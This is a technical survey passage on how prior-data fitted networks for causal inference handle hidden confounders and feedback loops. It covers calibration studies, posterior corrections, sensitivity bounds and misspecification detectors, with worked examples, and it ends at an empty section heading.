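Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN, whose training prior includes hidden confounders, on six small causal structures, with 100 simulated datasets for each. In five of the structures, the recorded variables are enough to identify the treatment's effect. In the sixth, a hidden variable influences both treatment and outcome, and the effect is not identifiable.

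The actual coverage of Do-PFN's prediction intervals matched the stated coverage for the structure with the hidden confounder. The intervals were slightly too wide for the identifiable structures.

So a network can learn to represent the uncertainty that a hidden confounder creates. However, Do-PFN had trained on worlds with hidden confounders, and the test datasets used the same three nonlinear functions and range of coefficients as the training data. Its good calibration therefore doesn't show how a network would perform if its training had left hidden confounders out. In a test of such a network, Do-PFN would be the comparison model.

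The intervals are also for individual outcomes, which is an easier test than testing intervals for the effect. In the linear Gaussian example, the model that ignores the confounder misses the true effect of 0 by a wide margin. Yet its 95% interval for the outcome under do(X = 1), −1.9 to 2.9, contains 89% of actual outcomes, because the error is small compared with the ordinary variation in Y.

Something similar may have helped Do-PFN. In the structure with the hidden confounder, the hidden variable has a standard deviation between 1 and 3, while the noise terms never exceed 0.3. Even a network that had the effect exactly right would need to make wide predictions, because the outcome depends on a variable the network doesn't receive. Non-identifiability, the explanation Robertson and colleagues give, therefore can't explain all of the spread. They also found a large spread in one identifiable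 structure, so a wide prediction by itself is not a sign of hidden confounding.

Robertson and colleagues found that Do-PFN was the most accurate of the methods they compared on the structure with the hidden confounder. They suggest that the data still contain traces of the causal mechanism, which narrow the range of plausible effects.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, analyze a model in which such a trace settles the effect completely. In its simplest form the model is

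Y = βX + ε

where ε may depend on X through a hidden confounder but averages zero. Taking averages of both sides gives mean(Y) = β × mean(X). If X averages 3 and Y averages 6, then β is 2, however strong the confounding. If X averages 0, the equation reveals nothing about β, and the posterior falls back on the prior. Their method fits each dataset from scratch, and in simulations its prediction intervals had close to the stated coverage at four sample sizes and three numbers of covariates.

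This works only because the equation has no unknown constant. Do-PFN's simulator has no constants in its equations either, so some of the network's accuracy under hidden confounding might come from regularities like this one, which real data may lack.

### A network trained without them

CausalPFN's training worlds all satisfy ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. A hidden confounder breaks this condition. Stith and colleagues point out that nobody can test ignorability in practice, so CausalPFN's users cannot check whether their data satisfy the condition it was trained under.

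Two of CausalPFN's developers coauthored *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, which reports that CausalPFN is often well calibrated on ACIC 2016, a collection of partly synthetic datasets. The paper attributes this partly to the benchmark and the training prior having similar amounts of confounding from recorded variables.

Other data have given worse results. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) built two simulations from medical records. The first concerns a procedure that might affect the risk of pancreatitis, with four recorded confounders and a true effect of 6.2 percentage points. The second concerns chemotherapy and the five-year risk of death or relapse in breast cancer, with eight recorded confounders and a true effect of 10.1 points. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes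 and measured how often the 95% interval for the average effect contained the true value. The last column gives the results for a conventional alternative, logistic regression with standard adjustment for the confounders.

| Scenario | Patients per dataset | CausalPFN coverage | CausalPFN interval width, points | Logistic regression coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis | 200 | 76.3% | 14.2 | 94.5% |
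| Pancreatitis | 500 | 67.4% | 9.1 | 94.7% |
| Pancreatitis | 1,000 | 54.3% | 6.5 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 67.1% | 19.6 | 93.5% |
| Breast cancer | 500 | 69.7% | 12.7 | 95.2% |
| Breast cancer | 1,000 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 95.4% |

In the pancreatitis rows, coverage collapsed as the sample size grew. CausalPFN's average error stayed at about 3 points at every size, while its intervals shrank by more than half. The intervals were also too narrow for the scatter of the estimates. When Mourao and colleagues shifted the intervals to remove the average error, coverage rose only to about 84% for pancreatitis and to between 69% and 74% for breast cancer.

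CausalPFN has an optional calibration step, which sets a "temperature" that widens or narrows its distributions. Mourao and colleagues used the software's native intervals and don't say whether they applied this step. A higher temperature would have raised coverage by widening the intervals, but it wouldn't have moved them towards the true effect.

CausalPFN received every confounder in both scenarios, so these results show that its intervals can fail even when the causal assumptions hold, but they don't test hidden confounding. Mourao and colleagues published their code and simulated data, so someone could run that test by deleting one of the eight confounders from the input in the breast cancer scenario. This would measure the intervals' coverage when a confounder is hidden from a network trained only on data without hidden confounding.

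### Why recorded confounders cause errors too

One possible reason for CausalPFN's errors is a problem called prior-induced confounding bias, which concerns recorded confounders. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* measures the amount of confounding in a dataset as

Δ = average effect − (average outcome of the treated − average outcome of the untreated)

We can estimate the difference in brackets quite precisely from the data, so the main difficulty is estimating Δ. If Δ is close to zero in nearly all the worlds in the training prior, the posterior estimate of Δ will shrink towards zero as well, and the estimated effect will be too close to the raw difference between treated and untreated people.

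The researchers drew 512 datasets of 10,000 observations from the priors of the networks CausalPFN, TabPFN and CausalFM. Δ was highly concentrated around zero for each prior. In other Bayesian models, this happens because the simulator draws the rule for who gets treated separately from the rule for outcomes, so the two rarely depend on the same characteristics.

The pull weakens as data accumulate, but perhaps more slowly than the standard error shrinks. Suppose the bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) and the standard error in proportion to n^(−1/2). Going from 1,000 to 16,000 observations then halves the bias but divides the standard error by four. A bias of one standard error becomes a bias of two, and the coverage of a 95% interval drops from 83% to 48%, even though the estimate is still converging on the true effect.

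Mourao and colleagues' results fit this account but don't test it. CausalPFN's average error was half that of a raw, unadjusted comparison for pancreatitis, and about a fifth for breast cancer at the two larger sizes. However, in the pancreatitis scenario confounding hides almost the whole effect, so pulling the estimate towards the raw difference looks the same as pulling it towards zero.

### What the posterior correction can fix

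The proposed remedy is a one-step posterior correction, which compares the network's predicted outcomes with the actual ones and adjusts the effect accordingly. It needs three quantities for each person: the predicted outcome with treatment, μ₁; the predicted outcome without it, μ₀; and the probability of receiving treatment, π. The corrected effect is the average over all people of

μ₁ − μ₀ + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

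where w is 1/π for treated people and −1/(1 − π) for untreated people, and the predicted outcome is the one for the treatment that the person actually received. To get a posterior instead of a single number, the researchers repeat this with many draws of the three functions from the network's posterior and random weights on the people.

For example, suppose half of all patients have a severe form of an illness. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Every severe case relapses, no mild case does, and the treatment has no effect. The relapse rate is then 80% among treated patients and 20% among untreated ones, a raw difference of 0.6. Now suppose a network removes only half of this confounding and predicts the following relapse rates.

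| | Predicted without treatment | Predicted with treatment | Actual, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Severe | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

The predictions imply an effect of 0.3. Among mild cases, they are too high by 0.4 for treated patients and by 0.1 for untreated ones, so they overstate the effect by 0.3. Among severe cases, they are too low by 0.1 for treated patients and by 0.4 for untreated ones, so they again overstate the effect by 0.3. Subtracting this 0.3 error gives the true effect of 0.

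If severity is missing from the data, the correction does not change the estimate. The best available predictions are then 0.8 for every treated patient and 0.2 for every untreated patient, which gives an estimate of 0.6. Both predictions are right on average, so there is no error to correct. As the dataset grows, the corrected posterior narrows around 0.6 at the normal rate. The theorem behind the correction assumes ignorability, so it does not cover this case.

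Even with all confounders recorded, the theorem behind the correction applies only if the errors in the predicted outcomes and treatment probabilities shrink fast enough. In tests of TabPFN on synthetic data, the relevant error fell at first but rose again beyond about 5,000 observations. The researchers attribute the rise to poor estimates of treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the weights become very large.

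They also compared corrected and uncorrected posteriors on the 77 ACIC 2016 datasets. The target was the distribution that a standard statistical estimator would approach with unlimited data. For TabPFN, one of two corrected versions came closest to the target in 71% of runs. The correction made less of a difference for CausalPFN, where the uncorrected posterior came closest in 54% of runs at one temperature and 40% at another.

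This work also shows that an interval can have the wrong width because a PFN outputs a separate distribution for each person, while the uncertainty of an average depends on how the individual errors are related. Suppose the uncertainty in each of 100 patients' effects has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation for the average effect is then 0.1 if the errors are independent and 1 if all patients share the same error. The network's output is compatible with both. Mourao and colleagues suspect that how CausalPFN constructs its intervals contributes to their poor coverage, and a wrong assumption about shared errors could be one cause.

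### Predicting which variables share a hidden cause

Correcting the output can't supply a class that the prior lacks, so some researchers put hidden confounders into training and give the network a way to report them. Blöbaum and colleagues built FoundCause with a fixed number of slots, each standing for one possible hidden cause. For slot k and variable i, the network estimates the probability S_ik that this cause influences the variable. Variables i and j share a hidden cause if at least one slot influences both, which has the probability

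C_ij = 1 − Π (1 − S_ik × S_jk)

where the product runs over all slots. For example, if the first slot influences the two variables with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the second with 0.3 and 0.2, then C_ij = 1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.06) = 0.74. The network then adjusts this value using statistics of the pair, such as their correlation.

To test this output, Blöbaum and colleagues hid some variables and checked how well FoundCause identified which pairs of the remaining variables had a hidden common cause. They compared it with CDFM, the other amortized network that can mark hidden confounders, and with FCI, a conventional algorithm based on conditional independence tests. The table gives F1 scores.

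| Test data | FoundCause | CDFM | FCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause's own training simulator | 0.299 | 0.111 | 0.197 |
| Five benchmark networks, hiding variables with several effects | 0.152 | 0.126 | 0.202 |
| 14 benchmark datasets, hiding variables at random | 0.087 | 0.052 | 0.064 |

These scores are low. At an F1 of 0.3 with equal precision and recall, seven in ten flagged pairs are false alarms, and the network misses seven in ten confounded pairs. FoundCause scored no higher even on data from its own simulator.

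A low F1 doesn't necessarily mean the probabilities are wrong, however. The score counts a pair as flagged only if its probability exceeds 0.5. Suppose one pair in ten has a hidden common cause and the data give no clue which. The correct output is 0.1 for every pair, so the network flags nothing and its F1 is zero. Only a calibration check would show whether the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

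Blöbaum and colleagues also retrained FoundCause without the part that predicts hidden causes. The F1 for ordinary arrows on the 14 benchmark datasets rose from 0.531 to 0.571. Both versions trained on the same simulated data, including the worlds with hidden confounders, so they differ in output format but not in prior. The result suggests that predicting hidden causes explicitly did not help the model find ordinary arrows.

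### Bounds for an assumed strength of confounding

In sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead assumes a maximum strength of hidden confounding, Γ, and calculates the lowest and highest effects consistent with both the data and that assumption. In one common version, the marginal sensitivity model, Γ limits how much a hidden variable can change a person's odds of treatment. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding, and a Γ of 2 means the hidden variable can at most double or halve the odds.

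In the relapse example with severity unrecorded, the overall odds of treatment are 1 to 1. They are 4 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so the true Γ is 4. An analyst who doesn't know this might start with Γ = 2. The treated half of the patients relapsed at a rate of 0.8. Nobody observed how the untreated half would have fared with treatment, but assuming Γ = 2 means that any type of patient is between half and twice as common among them as among the treated. The share who wouldn't relapse under treatment could therefore be as high as 0.4, twice the 0.2 in the treated half, which would make their relapse rate 0.6. The relapse rate if everyone were treated is then at least (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. The same reasoning gives a rate of at most 0.3 if nobody were treated, so the lowest possible effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

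| Assumed Γ | Lowest effect | Highest effect | Contains the true effect of 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | No |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.73 | No |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.75 | Yes |

The bounds contain the true effect only if the assumed Γ is large enough, and the data can't reveal how large that is.

Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a network to return such bounds in one pass. Training data are harder to make than for an effect network, because simulating a world gives its true effect but not its bounds. Their procedure is as follows:

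1. Draw a world with a hidden confounder U and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Pick a treatment and a set of patient characteristics. Among patients with those characteristics, keep the distribution of U fixed for those who received the treatment, since their outcomes appear in the data. Let it vary for the others, whose outcomes under that treatment nobody observed.
3. Find the distribution of U that maximizes the average outcome minus λ times the strength of confounding it requires. The result is one pair of numbers, a strength Γ and the upper bound that belongs to it.
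4. Lower λ in 50 steps, which makes confounding cheaper and traces out the upper bound for stronger and stronger confounding. Start each search from the previous solution, which made this step 1.9 times as fast. Repeat with the sign of the outcome reversed to get the lower bound.
5. Train the network to predict both bounds from the dataset, the patient characteristics, the treatment and Γ.

Javurek and colleagues prove that step 4 finds the bound for every Γ if the measure of confounding strength is convex and the target is an average. They trained a network for the marginal sensitivity model on 10,000 simulated datasets, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. On held-out synthetic data, its 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5%.

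This test measures coverage of the bounds rather than of the true effect. A network that returned perfect bounds for Γ = 2 in the relapse example would pass, even though those bounds miss the true effect.

Javurek and colleagues considered having the network output an interval for the effect itself, as Do-PFN does for outcomes. They rejected this because the data can at best determine the bounds, and where the effect lies between them depends entirely on the prior. That is correct, but their own method also needs an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Its advantage is that users can choose Γ and see how the conclusion changes with it, whereas Do-PFN's assumptions about the strength of confounding are fixed in its simulator. Both methods still depend on such an assumption when the user has no idea how strong the confounding might be.

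### A warning signal for time series

A network could also flag apparent effects that may not be real. Talupula and Sharma (2026), in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, built one that does this for measurements over time, such as factory sensor readings. Besides the effect, it outputs the probability that the true effect is zero, the probability that the effect is identifiable, and a predicted type of causal structure. In the main part of its training prior, 15% of the worlds have a hidden common cause that produces a strong association even though the treatment has no effect. In another 25%, treatment is random and has no effect.

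Talupula and Sharma tested the warnings on 1,000 datasets from the same mix of worlds. The network distinguished worlds with no effect from the rest with 94% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.04. Always predicting 40%, the share of worlds with no effect, would score 0.24. The network identified the structure type correctly 68% of the time. Talupula and Sharma compare this with 25% for random guessing among four types, but one type covers half the worlds, so always choosing it would be right 50% of the time.

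Talupula and Sharma did not test the warnings on structures outside the training prior, and they expect performance to get worse there. The strong results may also depend on a peculiarity of the simulator. Its main confounded worlds combine an unusually strong association with an effect of exactly zero. Hidden confounding in real data will often distort a nonzero effect by a moderate amount, and they say the network has not trained on that pattern. They add that two datasets with identical distributions can differ in whether the effect is identifiable, so no network could reliably determine this from the data.

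They also report that when training left out the worlds in which treatment is random and has no effect, the network's F1 for detecting zero effects stayed at 0.00 throughout, although the confounded worlds also have zero effect. This suggests that such warnings depend heavily on the training mix. But the missing class was not hidden confounding, and an F1 of zero means only that the network never correctly flagged a zero effect. It may still have assigned a somewhat higher probability of zero effect to such cases.

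### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train a model on data without hidden confounders and then evaluate it on data with them. Do-PFN would be a convenient starting point because its code is public and training it takes little compute.

1. Remove from its simulator every world with a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, and train one network on the rest and a comparison model on the full simulator.
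2. Have both networks output a distribution for the average effect, because intervals for individual outcomes can hide a large error.
3. Test both on datasets with weak, moderate and strong hidden confounding, and on datasets with none.
4. Separate the confounded datasets that a world without hidden confounding could also have produced from those that no such world could have produced.
5. Compare coverage and interval width at several sample sizes, up to the 2,200 observations that Do-PFN's training allows.
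6. Repeat with different shares of confounded worlds in the comparison model's prior.

For the first group of datasets in step 4, the interval of the network trained without hidden confounders should in theory halve in width each time the dataset quadruples, while the comparison model's interval should level off. The data in the second group look unlike anything in the narrower prior, so amortization error could make the interval of the network trained on that prior either wider or narrower than the exact posterior's.

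A smaller test could use networks that Robertson and colleagues have already trained. For each of their six structures, they trained a version of Do-PFN for five hours on data from that structure alone. Applying the version trained with a recorded confounder to data with a hidden one would give a first indication, provided that both datasets have the same number of columns.

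## What happens when the system contains feedback loops?

In theory, a network trained without feedback loops should give wrong answers with high confidence for many systems that contain them. Many graph networks can also output only acyclic graphs, so they couldn't represent a loop even if they had trained on one. No published experiment appears to withhold loops from an amortized network and then check its uncertainty, although work on time series might contain an exception. The evidence comes from theory, conventional methods, and gene networks whose simulators happen to lack loops.

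### Equations that must hold together

In an acyclic SCM, one can compute the variables one after another. A loop has no first variable. Take

X = 0.5Y + N₁

Y = 0.5X + N₂

where the noises are independent with variance 1. The usual reading is that X and Y take the values at which both equations hold, which is the equilibrium the system settles into. Suppose N₁ is 1, N₂ is 0, and both variables start at 0. Then X moves to 1, Y to 0.5, X to 1.25, Y to 0.625, and so on towards 1.33 and 0.67. Each trip around the loop adds a quarter as much as the trip before.

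Some pairs of equations have no such equilibrium. If both coefficients are 1, the equations together require N₁ + N₂ = 0, which almost never holds. If both are 2, the equations have exactly one solution, but a system that starts anywhere else moves away from it. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (Sethuraman and Fekri, 2025) excludes both cases by requiring the equations to be contractive, meaning that applying them brings any two states closer together. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) requires only that every subset of the equations has a unique solution, which the pair with coefficients of 2 satisfies. The subsets matter because an intervention removes equations, and the rest must still have a solution.

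Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, stresses that cyclic models need additional semantics, meaning a statement of what the equations describe. Timing shows why. The equilibrium reading keeps the noise fixed while the system settles. Suppose instead that X and Y each update once a day, using yesterday's value of the other, and that fresh noise arrives daily. Holding X at 2 still makes Y average 1, but the observational data depend on how one records them:

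| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| X and Y on the same day | Correlation of 0 |
| Averages over 30 days | Correlation of 0.78 |
| Equilibrium with fixed noise | Correlation of 0.8 |
| Today's Y regressed on yesterday's X | Slope of 0.5, the true effect |

The daily record doesn't need a cyclic graph because every arrow runs forward in time. Yesterday's X affects today's Y, which affects tomorrow's X. Everett and Fischer (2020) note in *Cycles in Causal Learning* that unrolling a loop in this way takes extra memory and data. They add that loops can appear in time series just because the measurements are too far apart to separate the steps.

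### What an acyclic model gets wrong

At equilibrium, X and Y each have variance 2.22 and their covariance is 1.78, so regressing Y on X gives a slope of 0.8. Intervening on X changes Y by only 0.5 per unit. The slope is larger because it also reflects Y's effect on X.

With Gaussian noise, an acyclic model in which X has variance 2.22 and Y equals 0.8X plus noise of variance 0.8 fits these data perfectly. With 1,000 observations, an analyst who assumes that X causes Y gets a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.84. The true effect is 16 standard errors from the estimate.

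The acyclic model also mispredicts the effect of a push, which adds 1 to the equation for X and leaves its dependence on Y in place. In the loop, the push raises X by 1.33 and Y by 0.67, but the acyclic model predicts rises of 1 and 0.8. Everett and Fischer call a missed loop a qualitative error because the analyst doesn't expect the effect to feed back to the variable that was pushed.

Negative feedback can hide an effect entirely. Let X be the output of a heater and Y the temperature of the room. Cold increases the heating and heating warms the room:

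X = −0.5Y + N₁

Y = 0.5X + N₂

At equilibrium X and Y are uncorrelated, and with Gaussian noise they are independent. A well-trained acyclic network should therefore report no link, even though setting X to 2 gives Y a mean of 1. Everett and Fischer prove a related theorem, that X and Y must be independent if their joint distribution equals p(x|y) × p(y|x). Their theorem uses a different definition of a cycle and doesn't cover the loop with two positive coefficients, where the correlation is 0.8.

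Other noise distributions can reveal a loop. If the noises in the positive loop are uniform, the residual from regressing Y on X is 0.8N₂ − 0.4N₁, and X is 1.33N₁ + 0.67N₂. The two are uncorrelated but not independent, since both contain both noises. The same happens when X is regressed on Y, so the data contradict both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". A posterior restricted to acyclic graphs can't use this evidence. Swapping X and Y leaves the system unchanged, so both directions fit equally badly, and which one the posterior favors depends on sampling noise, as with the tied coins earlier.

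### Networks that cannot output a loop

BCNP, Arrow and DAG-FM can output only acyclic graphs, which make up about one in 300 million of the possible directed graphs on ten variables. Arrow, for instance, predicts which pairs of variables are linked and then puts all the variables in order, which Thompson and colleagues present as a tractable way to enforce acyclicity. Their most immediate plans are to extend it to hidden confounders, interventional data and larger datasets, and they do not mention loops. The networks in *DCD-PFN* (2026) and *Learning Causal Graphs at Scale* (2025) also train only on acyclic graphs.

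*PerturbPFN* (Gao, Hernández-Lobato and Guo, 2026) describes a network that predicts how cells respond to drugs and removes loops in a separate step. It scores every possible arrow, then adds arrows from the highest score down, skipping any that would close a loop. If X → Y scored 0.9 and Y → X scored 0.85, it would leave out the second arrow. The network then makes its predictions from this single graph, so they don't reflect any uncertainty about the omitted arrow.

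Feedback loops complicate the held-out test because a network that can output only acyclic graphs gives the true graph a probability of exactly zero. Its log score is therefore minus infinity on every dataset with a loop, however cautious its output. Adding loops to the training data won't produce a comparison model, because the training loss would also be infinite. Scores that give partial credit, such as F1 and structural Hamming distance (SHD), are too lenient. For the positive loop, the answer "X → Y" finds one of the two arrows and earns an F1 of 0.67 and an SHD of 1, although the effect it implies is 60% too large.

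AVICI's output format allows loops, and Lorch and colleagues left out the acyclicity penalty when they trained the version for gene-expression data. But all their random training graphs were acyclic. Arrows in both directions between two variables would not be good evidence of a loop either, because AVICI also produced them in the two-variable test by Dhir and colleagues, where none of the systems contained a loop.

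### What an honest answer would look like

For Gaussian data, we can work out how uncertain a network should be. Rescale X and Y to variance 1 and keep their correlation of 0.8. Let b be the effect of X on Y and a the effect of Y on X. The noises X − aY and Y − bX must be uncorrelated, which gives

a = (0.8 − b) / (1 − 0.8b)

Every pair of values that satisfies this equation produces the same data, given suitable noise variances.

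| Effect of X on Y (b) | Effect of Y on X (a) | Kind of world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | X causes Y |
| 0 | 0.8 | Y causes X |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Loop that amplifies changes |
| 0.9 | −0.36 | Loop that dampens changes |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | Loop that dampens changes |

If the variables update in turn, the loop settles whenever the product ab lies between −1 and 1. That allows any b between −1 and 1, so the effect could be positive or negative. An interval that reflected this uncertainty would cover much of the range, unless the analyst had reason to think strong loops unlikely.

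A network limited to acyclic graphs can at best split its probability between the two directions here. It then estimates the effect as either 0 or about 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.83. This interval contains the true value of 0.5, so it would count as a success in a coverage test, even though the network gives almost no probability to values near 0.5. The same interval would miss effects of 0.9 and −0.5. In the heater example, there is no direction to be uncertain about.

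A "none of these" output would be right for the loop with uniform noise, where the data contradict both directions. It would be unjustified for Gaussian data, because the acyclic models fit perfectly and the probability of a loop should stay at its prior value. Wide intervals on the effect are a better answer in the Gaussian case. A network such as Do-PFN could give these intervals without a new output format if its simulator produced equilibrium data from loops.

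### Why FCI still works

FCI, the conventional algorithm used as a baseline for finding hidden confounders, assumes that the system has no feedback loops. Mooij and Claassen prove that FCI's output is still correct for many systems with loops, given unlimited data.

FCI uses only the conditional independences in the data, and it returns a graph in which either end of a link may be marked as undetermined. For every system with loops that meets the theorem's conditions, there are acyclic systems with the same independences. One can be built by linking every pair of variables within the loop and extending each arrow that enters the loop from outside to all the loop's members. FCI therefore returns the same graph for the original system and these acyclic ones, marking only what they have in common. Mooij and Claassen show that any conclusion about causes that holds in all the acyclic systems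 also holds in the original.

For example, let Z cause X, let W cause Y, and let X and Y cause each other. FCI would correctly infer that neither X nor Y causes Z or W, and would correctly leave the direction between X and Y undetermined. BCNP would have to pick one direction in every graph it sampled.

FCI can also rule out some loops. Variables in the same loop must have matching links to everything outside it, so a pair without matching links can't share a loop. But FCI can never confirm a loop, because some loop-free graph always has the same independences.

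The theorem assumes that every independence in the data reflects the graph according to a rule called σ-separation, but linear loops can violate this assumption. If four variables form a linear ring, each causing the next, opposite variables are independent given the other two, while σ-separation implies that they are dependent. Because FCI is cautious, it also provides little information on small problems. For X and Y alone, it returns one undetermined link, which is consistent with causation in either direction, a hidden confounder or a loop, and it doesn't estimate the effect.

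### Methods that model loops

Interventions make loops much easier to find. In the positive loop, setting X changes Y and setting Y changes X, which no acyclic model can reproduce. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (Mooij, 2013) combined observational and interventional data and found evidence of feedback in the Sachs protein measurements. If the feedback is real, this standard benchmark belongs to a withheld class for any network trained only on acyclic systems.

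Sethuraman and Fekri's method, DCCD-CONF, fits neural networks to one dataset at a time. It allows feedback loops and represents a hidden confounder as a correlation between two Gaussian noises. It was tested on simulated systems of ten variables, with 500 observations from each of ten single-variable interventions and 500 without any intervention. Its accuracy did not noticeably decline as the number of loops rose from zero to eight. With fewer than three interventions, however, it did about as well as competing methods, including some that assume acyclic graphs. All the simulated equations were contractive, as the method requires.

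Sethuraman and Fekri also applied it to 61 genes in melanoma cells grown under three conditions. Nobody knows the true graph, so they measured how well each method predicted the effects of held-out interventions, using negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Method | Allows loops | Allows hidden confounders | Control | With immune cells | With interferon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCCD-CONF | Yes | Yes | 1.375 | 1.245 | 1.235 |
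| LLC (linear) | Yes | Yes | 1.385 | 1.325 | 1.430 |
| NODAGS | Yes | No | 1.465 | 1.406 | 1.504 |
| DCDI | No | No | 1.523 | 1.367 | 1.517 |

The comparison between NODAGS and DCDI comes closest to isolating the value of allowing loops. NODAGS did better in two conditions and worse in the third, so these data provide little evidence that allowing loops improves the predictions by itself. Allowing for hidden confounders seems to have mattered more.

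These experiments measured accuracy and fit, not calibration. Some Bayesian methods, which also work on one dataset at a time, estimate uncertainty. *cyclinbayes* (2026) describes software that returns a posterior over linear graphs with loops, using non-Gaussian noise to identify them. In the positive loop, such noise lets an analyst recover N₁ and N₂ but not tell which belongs to which variable. Two pairs of equations therefore remain possible, the true pair and a pair with coefficients of 2, and the analyst can reject the second as unstable. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang et al., 2025) extends Bayesian inference to loops and hidden confounders together. On small problems, either method could supply a reference posterior for a held-out test of loops.

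### Simulators that leave loops out

Feedback loops are common in gene regulation, where they have been a withheld class by accident. In *MapPFN*, Sextro, Kłos and Dernbach (2026) trained a neural network to predict what happens to a cell when an experimenter disables one of its genes. They list cycles among the characteristic features of real gene networks, and their graph generator produces them. But SERGIO, the simulator that turns the graphs into cell data, accepts only acyclic graphs, so they deleted the weakest arrow in every loop before each simulation. They trained the neural network on 6,000 of these loop-free gene networks and then applied it to real cells.

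On the melanoma data, the network's error in the average activity of the genes was 0.32, against 0.11 for predicting no change. Fine-tuning on real cells reduced it to 0.09. On leukemia cells, the network without fine-tuning predicted changes about twice as large as the real ones. A lack of feedback that dampens changes could cause this overshoot, but on the melanoma cells the predicted changes were about the right size. Sextro and colleagues attribute the leukemia result to the choice of genes, more than half of which had never been disabled in the experiment. Real cells also differ from simulated ones in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the missing loops.

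Their other simulator would allow a cleaner test. It generates linear systems of 20 variables by solving all the equations at once with a matrix inversion, which works just as well with loops. One could train one network on acyclic systems and another, for comparison, on a mixture that includes loops, with the coefficients scaled so that every loop settles to a steady state. MapPFN doesn't output a graph, so both networks could share one output format. But they would need an added output for the average effect, because MapPFN generates individual cells, and the spread among cells doesn't measure uncertainty about that effect.

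## Can a model detect or correct for an unseen mechanism class?

A model can detect a withheld class if the data look unlike anything its training prior would produce. If some world in the prior produces the same data, no method can detect the class from those data. Two of the correction methods below restored coverage in experiments, but only when the error showed up in the data or a second, correct model could compensate for it. In the linear Gaussian confounding example, only a different prior or a new kind of data would help.

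### Comparing observed data with simulated data

Many amortized networks condense each dataset into a short list of summary numbers before producing a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues built a detector on this step:

1. During training, add a penalty that pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard normal distribution.
2. After training, simulate fresh datasets (1,000, for example) and compute their summaries.
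3. Compute the summary of the observed dataset, or of several if they are available.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of summaries.
5. Repeat step 4 with simulated datasets in place of the observed ones, to find how large the distance gets by chance. Raise an alarm if the observed distance exceeds 95% of these values.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity score k, which is highest for two identical summaries and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

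MMD² = average k within the simulated set + average k within the observed set − 2 × average k between the sets

Given unlimited data, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To see how it behaves, suppose the summary is a single number and k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). For one observed dataset with summary z, the formula becomes

MMD² = 0.577 + 1 − 1.414 × exp(−z²/4)

This gives a score of 0.16 at z = 0 and 1.55 at z = 4. Since 95% of simulated datasets score below 1.04, a summary of z = 4 is flagged.

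The summary determines what the detector can find. In the earlier task of estimating two means, the detector missed changes in the variance and the type of noise when the network used two summary numbers, but caught them when it used four. The extra sensitivity also hurt inference, since the four-number network had larger errors.

In the model of two-way decisions, the distance was 0.45 for clean data, 1.18 for slow responses, 2.33 for a mixture and 2.68 for fast guesses. The network's errors increased in the same order.

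Another experiment came closer to testing a missing mechanism. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, then simulated epidemics from three versions of the model that each lacked one component. The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm.

| Component missing from the test data | 1 time series | 2 time series | 5 time series |
|---|---|---|---|
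| Government interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
| Errors and delays in reporting | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
| A "carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

The detector raised no alarm on the real German data, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model is well specified for that period. This conclusion seems too strong, because the German data contain only one time series, and with one series the detector misses a discrepancy in the carrier stage 37% of the time. Causal analysts also usually have only one dataset.

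In another test, a network learned to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4 and then received the digits 5 to 9. The distance rose from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7, and the average error rose from 0.11 to between 0.75 and 0.99. But the digit 9 had the largest distance and the smallest error. In a version where the network also received the digit's label, unusual styles of familiar digits gave a distance of only 0.17 but an error of 0.90. An alarm is therefore a good reason to distrust an output, but the size of the distance does not reliably indicate how much wider the interval should be.

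None of these experiments involved causal graphs. But the method needs only a summary vector, so one could add the method to a network such as BCNP.

By 2026, Kühmichel and colleagues could describe detection as a routine part of amortized inference. Their BayesFlow 2 software checks whether the summary of the real data is typical of the simulated ones, using any standard outlier score. If the dataset looks unusual and its likelihood is computable, importance sampling can correct the posterior. This means drawing parameter values from the network's posterior and weighting each draw by

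P(D | θ) × P(θ) / q(θ | D)

where θ is the parameter value and q is the network's output. The weighted draws approximate the exact posterior under the assumed model. This removes amortization error but leaves the wrong prior in place, so on the confounding example a perfect correction would still return 0.45 to 0.55. The workflow wouldn't even apply it there, because the dataset looks ordinary.

### What no detector can find

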